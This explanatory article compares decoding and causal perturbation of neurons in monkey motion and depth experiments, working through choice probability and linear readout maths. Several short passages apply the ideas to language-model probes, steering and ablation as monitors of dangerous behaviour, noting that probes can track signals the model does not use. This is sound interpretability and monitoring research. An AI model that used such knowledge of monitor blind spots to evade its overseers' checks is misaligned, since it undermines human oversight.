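# When decoded brain signals and causal perturbation disagree, and what this means for monitoring AI models

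## Recording, decoding and perturbing neural activity

Neuroscientists have two main ways to find out what a brain area contributes to behaviour. They can record the electrical activity of its neurons while an animal looks at something and makes a choice, and search for activity that correlates with the choice. They can also test for causes by perturbing the area, which means silencing, exciting or destroying some of its neurons, and seeing whether the animal then behaves differently. Wurtz (2015), in *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, wrote that without perturbation "we have only a catalogue of connections and a collection of correlations".

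Decoding and perturbation often agree. In a fair number of well-studied cases, however, activity in a brain area predicts an animal's choice, but silencing the area barely changes the choice, or stimulating it pushes the choice in an unexpected direction. A similar problem arises with artificial intelligence. Researchers can read concepts from a language model's internal activity, and some want to use these readings to catch dangerous behaviour while the model runs. How far they can trust a reading depends partly on whether it tracks something that drives the model's behaviour or something that merely accompanies it.

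### The random-dot motion task

Much of the evidence from brains comes from monkeys doing one task or close variants of it. The monkey keeps its eyes on a small spot on a screen, and a patch of flickering dots appears away from the spot. Some of the dots move together in one direction, while the rest jump to random places. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (Huk and Meister, 2012) compares the effect to the snow on an analogue television. In the version used in *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992), the dots stay on for two seconds. Then the dots and the spot vanish, and two small lights come on, one for each of two opposite directions of motion, such as up and down. The monkey answers with a saccade, a rapid eye movement, to one of the lights. It gets a drop of water or juice for a correct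 answer and a short time-out for a wrong one.

The experimenter sets the difficulty by changing the coherence, the percentage of dots that move together. The direction of motion is obvious at 100% and hard to see at a few per cent. The computer repeatedly reselects which dots carry the signal, so at low coherence almost no dot keeps its course for more than two steps. The monkey therefore cannot succeed by following a single dot and has to combine faint motion across the patch and over time. Monkeys need four to six months of training to do this well.

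At 0% coherence there is no right answer, and the experimenter rewards half the trials at random. These trials are useful because the display favours neither light, so whatever makes the monkey pick one must lie in its own brain or in chance motion in the dots.

### The psychometric curve

Suppose the two directions are left and right. Plotting the share of rightward choices against the strength of motion, with leftward motion counted as negative, gives an S-shaped line, the psychometric curve. The paper *Ongoing, rational calibration of reward-driven perceptual biases* fits it with this formula:

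$$P(\text{right}) = \lambda + (1-2\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(c-b)}}$$

Here $c$ is the signed coherence and $\lambda$ is the lapse rate, which accounts for errors unrelated to the motion. The sensitivity $s$ sets how steeply choices change with the evidence. The bias $b$ is the coherence at which the monkey chooses each side equally often, so a positive $b$ means it leans left and needs some rightward motion to balance its choices.

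A hypothetical example shows why it is useful to distinguish $s$ from $b$. A monkey with no lapses, no bias and a sensitivity of 0.2 per percentage point of coherence chooses right on 88% of trials with 10% rightward motion and on 12% of trials with 10% leftward motion. Halving its sensitivity changes these rates to 73% and 27%. Keeping the original sensitivity but adding a bias of 5 percentage points towards the left changes them to 73% and 5%. An experimenter who tested only rightward motion would see the same drop in both cases and could not tell whether the monkey had become worse at judging motion or had come to favour the left.

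Published curves need some care, because many papers plot the percentage of correct answers against coherence and ignore direction. Britten and colleagues did so in 1992, with the formula

$$p = 1 - 0.5\,e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the threshold, the coherence at which the monkey gets 82% right, and $\beta$ is the steepness. On a plot of this sort a loss of sensitivity moves the whole curve to the right, which on the other sort of plot would be a sign of bias. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, for instance, describe a rightward shift after they silenced visual cortex, and by this they mean reduced sensitivity, which they measure as one divided by the threshold.

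### Tuning and decoding

A neuron sends signals as spikes, brief electrical pulses that an electrode can pick up. Nearly all neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex, are sensitive to the direction of motion within a limited patch of the visual field, called the receptive field. A neuron's tuning curve plots its firing rate against the direction of motion. The curve peaks at the neuron's preferred direction, and the opposite direction is called the null direction. As coherence rises, an MT neuron's firing rate increases linearly for preferred motion and decreases, less steeply, for null motion.

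In 1992, Britten and colleagues matched the size and position of the patch of dots, the dots' speed and the axis of motion to each neuron they recorded. They then asked how well an observer could judge the direction of motion from that neuron's spike counts alone. For one example neuron, the threshold was 4.4% coherence, compared with 6.1% for the monkey on the same trials. Most of the 216 neurons, recorded from three monkeys, were about as sensitive as the monkey itself.

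Population decoding applies the same idea to many neurons at once. The simplest decoder multiplies each neuron's spike count $r_i$ by a weight $w_i$, sums the products, and outputs "right" if the sum exceeds a criterion. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, used a more elaborate decoder on 1,000 simulated neurons sensitive to heading, the direction in which an animal is travelling. It computed how likely each heading was given all the responses, then selected the side, left or right, with the greater total likelihood. A decoder's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with chance, the accuracy expected from guessing. Soyuhos, Zirnsak and colleagues (2026), in *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex*, decoded which of 24 positions held a stimulus, so chance was 1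 in 24.

The experimenter chooses the decoder's weights to make its predictions accurate. The rest of the brain has its own readout weights, which describe how strongly each neuron affects what the animal does. These may differ from the decoder's weights, and they can't be determined from a recording alone.

### Choice probability

A decoder can learn about the stimulus or about the choice, and on easy trials these are nearly the same thing. *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (Britten, Newsome and colleagues, 1996) separated them by comparing trials with the same motion direction and coherence. It sorted one neuron's spike counts from these trials into two groups, according to whether the monkey had chosen the neuron's preferred direction or the null direction. The choice probability is the chance that a count drawn at random from the preferred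 group is larger than one drawn at random from the null group. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing doesn't predict the choice, and 1 means that it predicts the choice perfectly. A value below 0.5 means that the neuron tends to fire more before choices against its preferred direction. The choice correlation expresses the same relationship as a correlation coefficient.

The average choice probability across 299 MT neurons in four monkeys was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Neurons fired roughly 7% more when the monkey was about to choose their preferred direction. This effect is small, and only 25–29% of the neurons individually differed reliably from chance, depending on the stimulus. But 84% of those that did were above 0.5.

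Chance clumps in the dots could have produced this result by pushing the neuron's firing and the monkey's choice in the same direction. So Britten and colleagues also showed identical dots on every trial, and the choice probabilities stayed about the same. When they moved the dots outside a neuron's receptive field, its firing no longer correlated positively with the choice. They also found that the difference in firing between the two choices emerged within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the neural response and then held steady, which they took as a sign that MT signals contribute to the decision rather than reflect it. That may well be right about MT, but the inference is weaker as a general rule, because a neuron that plays no part in the decision can still have a choice probability above 0.5 if its random fluctuations are correlated with those of neurons that do.

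### Ways to perturb neurons

Methods for perturbing neural activity differ in their physical mechanism and just as much in how long they act, from milliseconds to the rest of the animal's life.

Microstimulation is among the faster ways to perturb neural activity. The experimenter passes a small current through the tip of an electrode, and nearby neurons fire. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates* (Yun, Mishler and colleagues, 2023), single pulses of 5 to 50 microamperes evoked spikes in the motor cortex of macaques with delays of up to 12 milliseconds. Inhibition usually followed and could last 150 milliseconds, so even one pulse can suppress activity as well as evoke it. The current also spreads to neurons that the experimenter did not target. According to Wurtz, the main drawback of microstimulation is that it makes neurons fire together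 that probably never do so in normal life.

Optogenetics is similarly fast but takes preparation. Researchers first give neurons a light-sensitive protein, using a virus or a specially bred strain of mouse. Light then opens a channel or drives a pump in the cell's membrane, making the neuron more or less active. To silence a patch of mouse cortex, experimenters often use light to activate inhibitory neurons, which suppress the excitatory neurons around them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, found that this cut the firing of nearby excitatory cells by more than 80% at laser powers of 0.5 to 1.5 milliwatts. Light-driven pumps in the excitatory cells themselves needed about ten times the power. The silencing extended about a millimetre, further than the light did, because cells outside the beam lost the input that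 normally keeps them active. When the light went off, firing typically rebounded above its usual level. Still, experimenters can turn the light on in randomly chosen trials, so that silenced and normal trials are only seconds apart.

Chemogenetics uses a drug instead of light. A virus carries the gene for an engineered receptor into chosen neurons, usually one of the DREADDs (designer receptors exclusively activated by designer drugs). Puchik and Kagan (2025) explain in *Probing the staying power of chemogenetics* that the body's own chemicals do not affect these receptors, and that the matching drug silences or excites only the cells that carry them. *Single caudate neurons encode temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action* gives an expected window of about 15 to 120 minutes after injection into a muscle for one dose to work. Nagai, Hori and colleagues (2025) found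 in *Longitudinal assessment of DREADD expression and efficacy in the monkey brain* that receptor levels in macaques peaked around 60 days after the virus injection and held for about a year and a half, long enough for many sessions with the same animal.

To cool the cortex, a surgeon implants a small loop of tubing against it, and a pump sends chilled methanol through the loop. Soyuhos and colleagues used such loops to silence parietal cortex while they recorded from the frontal lobe. According to *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance*, cortex stops responding below 20 °C and works normally again above 24 °C, so it stays silent for about as long as it is kept cold. Tissue temperature rises by 10 to 20 °C with each millimetre from the loop, so a loop at 2 °C should silence cortex out to one or two millimetres.

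Muscimol is a drug that mimics GABA, the brain's chief inhibitory transmitter. The experimenter injects a tiny volume through a fine tube, and neurons around the tip stop firing; Hou and colleagues recorded no spikes at their injection sites. Behaviour can change within minutes, and the animal recovers within a day or so. The control trials usually come from a separate block, perhaps an hour away, and a monkey's performance drifts over a session even without an injection. It is also hard to tell afterwards how far the drug spread.

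Lesions are the oldest method. Surgeons remove tissue by suction, destroy it with the heat of an electric current, or inject a toxin that kills neurons but leaves the surrounding structure in place. The damage is permanent, but the loss of ability often fades over days or weeks as other parts of the brain take over, which neuroscientists call compensation. A test a month after surgery therefore examines a brain that has already changed in response to the damage.

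### Present, needed, enough

Recording and decoding test only whether an area holds information about the choice. Silencing and lesions test whether the area is necessary, meaning that the animal needs it to choose as it normally does. Stimulation tests whether activating the area is sufficient to change the choice.

Recording, stimulation and inactivation give consistent results in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes. Wurtz recounts how experimenters found neurons there that fire before saccades. These recordings did not establish whether the neurons produced the eye movement or only carried a copy of the command. Electrical stimulation then evoked saccades that landed in the part of the visual field to which the stimulated neurons responded. Inactivating one side with muscimol made saccades towards the opposite side start later and fall short.

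Silencing and stimulation can both give ambiguous results. If silencing an area doesn't change behavior, the animal may have another way to reach the same answer, or the drug may have missed part of the area. If stimulating an area changes a choice, the area can influence choices, but the animal might not rely on it without stimulation.

Four cortical areas recur in this work. MT supplies the motion signals for the dots task, and its neurons fire at a fairly constant rate while the dots are on. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) lies further along the path from vision to eye movement. Its average firing rate ramps up or down as the monkey decides, and ramps faster when coherence is higher, but researchers dispute whether the ramp drives the choice. The dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) both contain neurons with a preferred heading. These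 neurons respond to the flow of the visual scene and to vestibular signals, which come from the balance organs of the inner ear.

These methods have close counterparts in artificial networks. A language model predicts the next piece of text by turning its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. These numbers are its activations, and researchers can read every one of them exactly, which no electrode allows in a brain. A probe, the counterpart of a decoder, is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations from labelled examples, such as true and false sentences. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, a typical probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and converts the result into a probability that the example has the labelled property. Steering resembles stimulation. The researcher picks a direction $v$ in the space of activations, replaces $h$ with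 $h + av$, where $a$ sets the strength, and observes how the model's output changes. Ablation resembles silencing or a lesion: the researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average, or subtracts from $h$ the part that lies along $v$. Just as a decoder's weights can differ from the brain's readout weights, a probe's weights can differ from those the model uses, because training fits $w$ to the labels, and the model's later layers may use that direction weakly or not at all.

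## Why a signal can predict a choice without causing it

Recording and perturbation measure different quantities, even in a perfect experiment with unlimited data. A simple model makes the difference exact by assuming that the brain estimates a property of a stimulus, such as heading, from a weighted sum of neurons' responses (a linear readout). *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* derives how choice probabilities in such a model depend on the readout weights and on the noise that neurons share. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, extended the model to several brain areas, partly to explain why VIP neurons predict a monkey's heading choices better than MSTd neurons do, even though silencing VIP impairs those choices less.

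### The readout equations

Let $r$ be the list of all the neurons' responses on one trial, and $f(s)$ the list of their average responses to a stimulus $s$. Responses vary from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same. The noise covariance $\Sigma$, a square table of numbers, describes this variation. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance $\sigma_k^2$, and the other entries measure how far each pair of neurons varies together. With readout weights $w$, the estimate for stimuli close to zero (straight ahead, say) is

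$$\hat{s} = w^{T}\,(r - f(0))$$

The estimate is right on average if $w^{T}f' = 1$, where $f'$ lists how much each neuron's average response changes when the stimulus changes by one unit. The variance of the estimate is $w^{T}\Sigma w$. Its square root, $\vartheta$, is the behavioural threshold, defined here as the difference between two stimuli that the animal can tell apart about 68% of the time.

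The choice correlation of neuron $k$ is the correlation between $r_k$ and $\hat{s}$ at a fixed stimulus. The covariance of $r_k$ with the weighted sum is $\sum_j w_j\Sigma_{kj}$, which is the $k$-th entry of $\Sigma w$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$C_k = \frac{(\Sigma w)_k}{\sigma_k\sqrt{w^{T}\Sigma w}}, \qquad (\Sigma w)_k = w_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\Sigma_{kj}$$

The term $w_k\sigma_k^2$ comes from the neuron's own influence on the estimate, and the sum after it comes from all the other neurons with which it shares noise. But if an experimenter perturbs neuron $k$ by raising its firing by $\delta$ and leaves the others alone, the estimate moves by $w_k\delta$, which does not depend on $\Sigma$.

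In a large population, the shared term dominates. If 1,000 neurons have equal weights, a variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.1 between every pair, each has a choice correlation of 0.318. Another neuron that shares the same noise but has a weight of zero has a choice correlation of 0.315, a difference too small to detect in any realistic recording.

Monkeys in most of these tasks give only a left-or-right answer, so experimenters usually measure choice probability. If the noise is normally distributed, a choice correlation of $C_k$ corresponds to a choice probability of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(C_k/\sqrt{2})$, which is nearly linear in $C_k$. The average choice probability in MT is 0.55, which corresponds to a choice correlation of about 0.11.

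### Two correlated neurons

Two neurons are enough to produce a complete disagreement. Give each a variance of 1 and their noise a correlation of 0.8, and let the brain read only the first:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $\Sigma w = (1,\,0.8)$ and $w^{T}\Sigma w = 1$, so the choice correlations are 1 and 0.8. The second neuron's choice probability would be about 0.88, far higher than is usual in MT. Yet pushing it alone, by any amount, moves the choice by zero, and so does silencing it. (A real electrode might well excite the first neuron too, and the choice would then move for a reason unconnected with the second neuron's weight.)

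Gu and colleagues found the same effect in their simulation of 1,000 heading-sensitive neurons. In one version, the decoder used 500 neurons and ignored the other 500, and neurons with similar preferred headings shared noise, including across the two groups. The ignored neurons still had choice probabilities above 0.5, and these rose as noise correlation depended more steeply on how similar the neurons' preferred headings were. In another version, where the two groups shared no noise, the choice probabilities of the other 500 neurons stayed at chance until the decoder gave those neurons some weight.

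Now suppose that only the first neuron responds to the stimulus, so that $f' = (1,\,0)$, and that the brain makes the best use of both. The most precise unbiased estimate always comes from weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}f'$, which here is $(1,\,-0.8)$. Subtracting 0.8 times the second neuron's firing removes the 64% of the first neuron's noise variance that the two neurons share. This lowers the variance of the estimate from 1 to 0.36, and the threshold from 1 to 0.6. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) gives the general rule that a neuron that does not respond to the stimulus still adds information if its firing correlates with the best estimate available from the others.

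With these weights, $\Sigma w = (0.36,\,0)$, and the choice correlations are 0.6 and 0. One extra unit of firing in the second neuron lowers the estimate by 0.8, although its natural firing has no correlation with the choice. Silencing it would bring the threshold back up to 1 and bias the estimate upwards, because the readout would no longer subtract the neuron's usual firing. Changing only the weights, with the same two neurons and the same shared noise, can therefore produce either a strong predictor with no influence or a strong influence with no predictive value.

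For a readout of this optimal kind, the covariance cancels out of the equation for choice correlation:

$$C_k = \frac{\vartheta}{\vartheta_k}, \qquad \vartheta_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{f'_k}$$

Here $\vartheta_k$ is the neuronal threshold, the smallest difference that an observer could detect from neuron $k$ alone. A neuron with a threshold twice the animal's should have a choice correlation of 0.5. In the example, the first neuron's threshold is 1 and the behavioural threshold is 0.6, which gives 0.6 as before. The formula is useful because an experimenter can check it one neuron at a time. Measuring $\Sigma$ would require recording many neurons at once, and the number of entries to estimate grows faster than the amount of data.

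### Filters and patterns

Researchers who decode human brain scans face a related problem, because they can see their decoder's weights and can mistake them for a map of where the brain does something. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish filters from patterns in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the recording channels. A pattern is how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For the optimal readout of the two neurons, the filter is $(1,\,-0.8)$ and the pattern is $(1,\,0)$, so the second neuron has a large weight but carries none of the signal.

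The paper's example has two channels and two experimental conditions. Average activity differs between conditions only in the first channel, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, compared with 0.04 for the second. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first, which cancels noise the channels share. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. Nonzero weights on both channels show only that at least one of them carries the signal.

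Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the recorded data gives the pattern, up to a scale factor. The numerator of the choice correlation, $(\Sigma w)_k$, has the same form. The choice correlations across neurons are therefore the pattern for the brain's readout, apart from scaling by each neuron's variability, while a perturbation tests the filter. Neither this pattern nor this filter has to match the weights of a decoder that an experimenter has trained. The same geometry applies to a probe and a steering direction in a language model.

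### Noise that looks like the stimulus

A readout can average out noise that is independent in each neuron, and it can sometimes subtract noise that neurons share, as in the two-neuron example. It can do neither with noise that moves the whole population exactly as a change in the stimulus would. Theorists call this information-limiting noise, and it adds a term proportional to $f'f'^{T}$ to the covariance:

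$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \varepsilon f'f'^{T}, \qquad \vartheta^2 = \frac{1}{f'^{T}\Sigma_0^{-1}f'} + \varepsilon$$

The second equation gives the squared threshold of the best linear readout. Its first part usually shrinks as the population grows, but $\varepsilon$ does not. Suppose the other noise contributes $1/N$ for $N$ neurons and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The squared threshold is then 0.02 with 100 neurons and 0.0101 with 10,000, and it stays above 0.01 however many neurons are added. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues suggest that $\varepsilon$ probably arises because the cortex receives its input from a smaller set of neurons and inherits their noise along with their signal.

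Noise of this kind makes choice correlations nearly useless for identifying which neurons the brain reads. If it dominates, then $(\Sigma w)_k$ is close to $\varepsilon f'_k$ for any unbiased set of weights spread over many neurons, and $\vartheta^2$ is close to $\varepsilon$. Substituting both gives $C_k \approx \vartheta/\vartheta_k$, the same value as for an optimal readout. This holds even for neurons with a weight of zero. A match between measured and predicted choice correlations can therefore show that the animal wastes little information, but many different sets of neurons could be supplying that information. *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?* (Pitkow, 2015) reports a pattern consistent with such noise in VIP, an area that did not appear to influence behaviour.

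Researchers disagree about whether the cortex has a hard limit of this sort. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports signs of one in the visual cortex of awake mice, based on recordings of hundreds of neurons at a time. Moosavi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in September 2026, using recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. The mice passively viewed stripes whose orientation varied by a few degrees. The largest noise components overlapped with the signal, but not enough to cap the information. When the researchers applied one of the earlier methods to simulated data with no limit, the information still appeared to level off.

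This result weakens the case for a strict ceiling, at least in passive mice. It weakens the argument about choice signals less, because that argument depends only on substantial shared noise in the direction of the signal. In one of the mice, information should eventually grow roughly with the square root of the number of neurons, so doubling the population would increase information by about 43%, compared with 100% if the neurons were independent.

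### Where choice signals come from

These equations describe signals that flow from neurons to the choice, but real brains have connections in both directions. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021) extends the theory of choice probability to include feedback. *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex* (Macke and Nienborg, 2019) sorts the possible sources of a choice signal by the direction of cause and effect.

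Under feedforward influence, random variation in a sensory neuron's firing changes the decision. Feedback works in the other direction, with the decision, or an expectation that precedes it, changing the neuron's firing. The two can form a loop, in which an early lean towards "up" increases the firing of neurons that favour "up", which strengthens the lean. A common input, such as noise inherited from upstream, affects the neuron and the choice separately, even if neither influences the other.

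Macke and Nienborg give a reason to doubt that general common inputs, such as drowsiness and motivation, explain much of the correlation between neural firing and choice in tasks like judging up against down. A general rise in excitability would increase firing both in neurons that prefer up and in those that prefer down, so one group would have positive choice correlations and the other negative ones. But experimenters usually find that both groups fire more before choices of their own preferred direction. To produce that pattern, a common input would have to affect each neuron according to its tuning.

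Previous trials can also link neural activity to choice, because animals tend to repeat or avoid recent choices and traces of those choices appear in neural activity. In one experiment on the visual area V2 that Macke and Nienborg review, the monkey's previous choice helped to predict both a neuron's spike count and the next choice. However, the previous choice lost most of its power to predict the spike count once the analysis accounted for the preceding spike count and the current choice. This suggests that, in that task at least, the choice signal arose mainly within the trial.

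Correlations cannot in general show whether the neuron affects the choice or the choice affects the neuron, because both can produce identical data. An experimenter needs a perturbation or some further assumption to decide between them.

### Evidence from timing

If a neural signal causes a choice, we can assume it should act while the animal is using the evidence. Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron’s causal effect*, applied this assumption to V2 neurons that respond to depth. Two macaques watched a patch of dots for two seconds and reported whether it was nearer or farther than its surround. The patch's depth changed at random 96 times a second. On the trials used for the analysis, it favoured neither answer overall, so chance runs of near or far frames could sway the monkey. The researchers compared the frames before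 "near" choices with those before "far" choices, over 17,200 trials, and worked out how much weight the monkeys gave the evidence at each moment.

The monkeys relied mostly on the beginning of the stimulus and gave later evidence steadily less weight. If V2 choice signals came only from the effect of neural noise on the decision, they should have faded at the same rate. Instead, the average choice probability among the 57 of 76 neurons with values above 0.5 rose for about 500 milliseconds and then stayed level. This changes how to interpret the steady choice signal that Britten and colleagues found in MT. Its early start may still reflect a feedforward contribution, but a signal that persists after the animal has stopped using the evidence needs another explanation.

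Two more results from the same experiment point towards feedback. Choice probabilities fell when the monkeys were offered a larger reward and made better use of the stimulus, whereas a purely feedforward account predicts a rise. Neurons also responded more strongly to each depth when the monkey was about to choose the neurons' preferred depth. This increase averaged 16%, more than neural noise alone could produce, and it multiplied the response instead of adding a constant, much as attention does. Nienborg and Cumming concede that the data might also fit a sufficiently rich arrangement in which neurons that the brain does not read are correlated with others that it does. Their results contradict the narrower idea that choice probabilities reflect only the effect of the recorded neurons' own noise on the decision, but V2 may still contribute to the choice.

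The monkeys in that experiment settled on their own way of weighting the evidence. Levi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, controlled the weighting by varying when the motion was strong. Two macaques saw seven 150-millisecond pulses of motion and reported the net direction. The motion was equally strong throughout on average in 23 "flat" sessions, weak in the early pulses in 22 "late" sessions, and weak in the late pulses in 26 "early" sessions. The monkeys put most weight on the early pulses in the flat and early sessions, and on the late pulses in the late sessions. The researchers recorded groups of neurons in MT during the task, 583 units in all.

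They trained one decoder to predict the direction of motion from the group's activity and another to predict the monkey's choice. The choice decoder's choice probability rose above 0.6 during the motion and always peaked after the pulses the monkey relied on most. In the early sessions, the choice signal kept rising through pulses that the monkey largely ignored. Choice probability exceeded 0.7 after the motion had ended, while the monkey waited to respond. MT's responses to the motion itself also grew stronger for the late pulses in the early sessions, even though those pulses mattered least.

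The choice decoder also weighted the neurons differently from the direction decoder. A neuron's sensitivity to the motion had a correlation of 0.65 with its weight in the direction decoder but only 0.04 with its weight in the choice decoder. In the linear model, added activity $v$ changes the estimate by $w\cdot v$. If the brain reads MT with weights like the direction decoder's, a large choice signal could therefore change the judgement very little. Because the two sets of weights differ, Levi and colleagues also reject simple feedback, which should have strengthened the neurons that favoured the chosen direction.

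A weakness of their design is that both monkeys went through the sessions in the same order (flat, late, then early), with different neurons recorded in each. The researchers argue that gradual learning does not explain the neural changes, because these did not follow a single trend across the three stages. Interleaved blocks would test this better. Even if a choice signal arrives too late to affect the decision, the rest of MT's activity may still affect it strongly.

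### What stimulation and silencing should do

Each source leads to different expectations for a perturbation confined to the neurons that show the choice signal.

| Source of the choice signal | Stimulating the neurons | Silencing the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward influence | Choices shift towards the neurons' preferred stimulus | Sensitivity usually falls; bias appears if one preference loses more neurons than the other |
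| Feedback only | No shift | No change in choices |
| Common input, with no readout of these neurons | No shift | No change in choices |
| A loop of feedforward and feedback | Choices shift, but only until the animal commits itself | Sensitivity falls if the silencing comes early enough |
| Previous trials, if these neurons pass the history on | Bias in later choices | Past trials have less influence, while sensitivity can stay the same |

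Some evidence from mice supports the last row. According to Macke and Nienborg, silencing the posterior parietal cortex with light reduced the bias from earlier choices.

Feedback and common input give the same two null results in the table. To tell them apart, an experimenter can silence the area that supposedly sends the feedback while recording from the sensory neurons. If the choice signal remains, it must have some other source.

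The entry for silencing under feedforward influence includes "usually" because an area can contribute to a choice and still be dispensable. Suppose two areas, $x$ and $y$, each supply an unbiased estimate, with independent noise of variance 3 in $x$ and 1 in $y$, and the brain takes the plain average. The variance of the average is $(3+1)/4 = 1$. If $x$ is silenced and the brain relies on $y$ alone, the variance is still 1, so the animal performs as well as before. If $y$ is silenced instead, the variance triples. Silencing has these different effects even though the two areas had equal weight in the average, and even though choice correlations, relative to their values under an optimal readout, were three times as large in $x$ as in $y$.

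Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues turned this reasoning into a way of recovering the weights. For two areas with independent noise,

$$\frac{a_x}{a_y} = \frac{\beta_x}{\beta_y}\cdot\frac{\vartheta_{-x}^2}{\vartheta_{-y}^2}$$

where $a_x$ is the weight on area $x$, $\beta_x$ is the ratio of its measured choice correlations to the optimal ones, and $\vartheta_{-x}$ is the behavioural threshold with $x$ silenced. In the example, $\beta_x/\beta_y$ is 3 and the squared thresholds have a ratio of 1 to 3, which correctly gives equal weights. The formula needs both kinds of experiment, and it assumes that silencing is complete and that the brain only rescales the remaining estimate. If the areas share noise, the equation needs a further term for the amount they share, which is hard to measure directly. If other areas take over the lost function, the threshold after silencing no longer reveals how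 the intact brain weighted them.

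## Electrical stimulation of neurons whose preferences are known

If a group of neurons contributes to a decision, stimulating it should push choices towards the stimulus those neurons prefer. MT is a good place to test this because neighbouring MT neurons share a preferred direction of motion. They form columns that run through the thickness of the cortex, and a weak current can excite one column more than its neighbours.

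### Motion direction in MT

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes how Salzman, Britten and Newsome ran this test on three monkeys doing the random-dot task. They looked for sites where the neurons' preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres of electrode travel, and matched the dots to those neurons, as in the recording experiments. On a random half of the trials, they passed pulses of 10 microamperes through the electrode for as long as the dots were on.

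The current reliably changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites. At 29 of those, the choices shifted towards the neurons' preferred direction. Because the psychometric curve moved sideways, the effect can be measured as the percentage of coherent dots that would have produced the same shift. It was 7.7% at one site and 20.1% at another.

Several details make it unlikely that the current simply triggered an eye movement. The preferred direction varied from site to site, and so did the position of the light the monkey had to look at to report that direction. In one case, two sites only 250 micrometres apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank greatly or vanished when the dots lay outside the receptive field of the stimulated neurons.

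The monkeys also had no incentive to follow the current. They were rewarded for judging the dots correctly, with or without it, so they lost some rewards when it swayed them. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation in visual cortex, reports that they compensated by leaning towards the null direction on trials without current, which they had not done in earlier sessions without stimulation. This kept their two answers roughly balanced over the session. A monkey that could tell when the current was on would have earned more by leaning only on those trials, so leaning on the other trials too suggests that the monkeys couldn't tell. Because of this lean, comparing stimulated trials with an earlier session, rather than with unstimulated trials from the same session, would underestimate the effect.

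Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, tested whether the current affects confidence as real motion does. On some trials, their two monkeys could decline to judge the motion and take a smaller, guaranteed reward. Stimulation made them choose this safe option slightly less often overall, whereas they should have chosen it more often if the current merely confused them. The current made them more willing to judge motion in the neurons' preferred direction and less willing to judge motion in the opposite direction. Across 63 sites in MT and the neighbouring area MST, the shift in confidence was strongly correlated with the shift in choices (0.87). The current had nearly the same effect as adding real motion to the display, except that it also lowered sensitivity by about 17%, as if it added some noise.

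### When neurons also have a preferred depth

The current had no reliable effect at 32 of the 62 original sites, although the neurons there had clear preferred directions. One likely reason is that most MT neurons also respond best to a particular binocular disparity, the difference in an object's position between the two eyes' images, which is a cue to its depth. Strongly disparity-tuned neurons cluster in patches, with weakly tuned ones in between.

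DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, asked whether both kinds of patch contribute to judgements of direction. They stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys, all with strong direction tuning, and showed the dots at a depth that suited the neurons. Disparity was irrelevant to the task, yet in two of the monkeys a site's disparity tuning largely determined whether stimulation worked. The current had an effect equivalent to 38.7% coherence at one weakly disparity-tuned site, but no effect at a strongly tuned site in the same animal. Across sites, the strength of disparity tuning correlated with the size of the effect at −0.69 in one monkey and −0.52 in the other. In the third monkey the correlation was −0.03, and the current often worked at strongly tuned sites.

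Poorer information about direction probably does not explain the ineffective sites. In 571 separate recordings, DeAngelis and Newsome found no reliable relationship between the strength of disparity tuning and the strength or sharpness of direction tuning, although they did not measure full direction-tuning curves at the stimulated sites. A decoder could therefore have read direction from either kind of patch.

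The current did excite the neurons. When one of the two monkeys later judged depth instead of direction, the pattern reversed, and stimulation affected its judgements most at strongly disparity-tuned sites and little or not at all at weakly tuned ones. In the linear model, the readout weights on the same kind of neuron seem to have depended on the question the monkey was answering.

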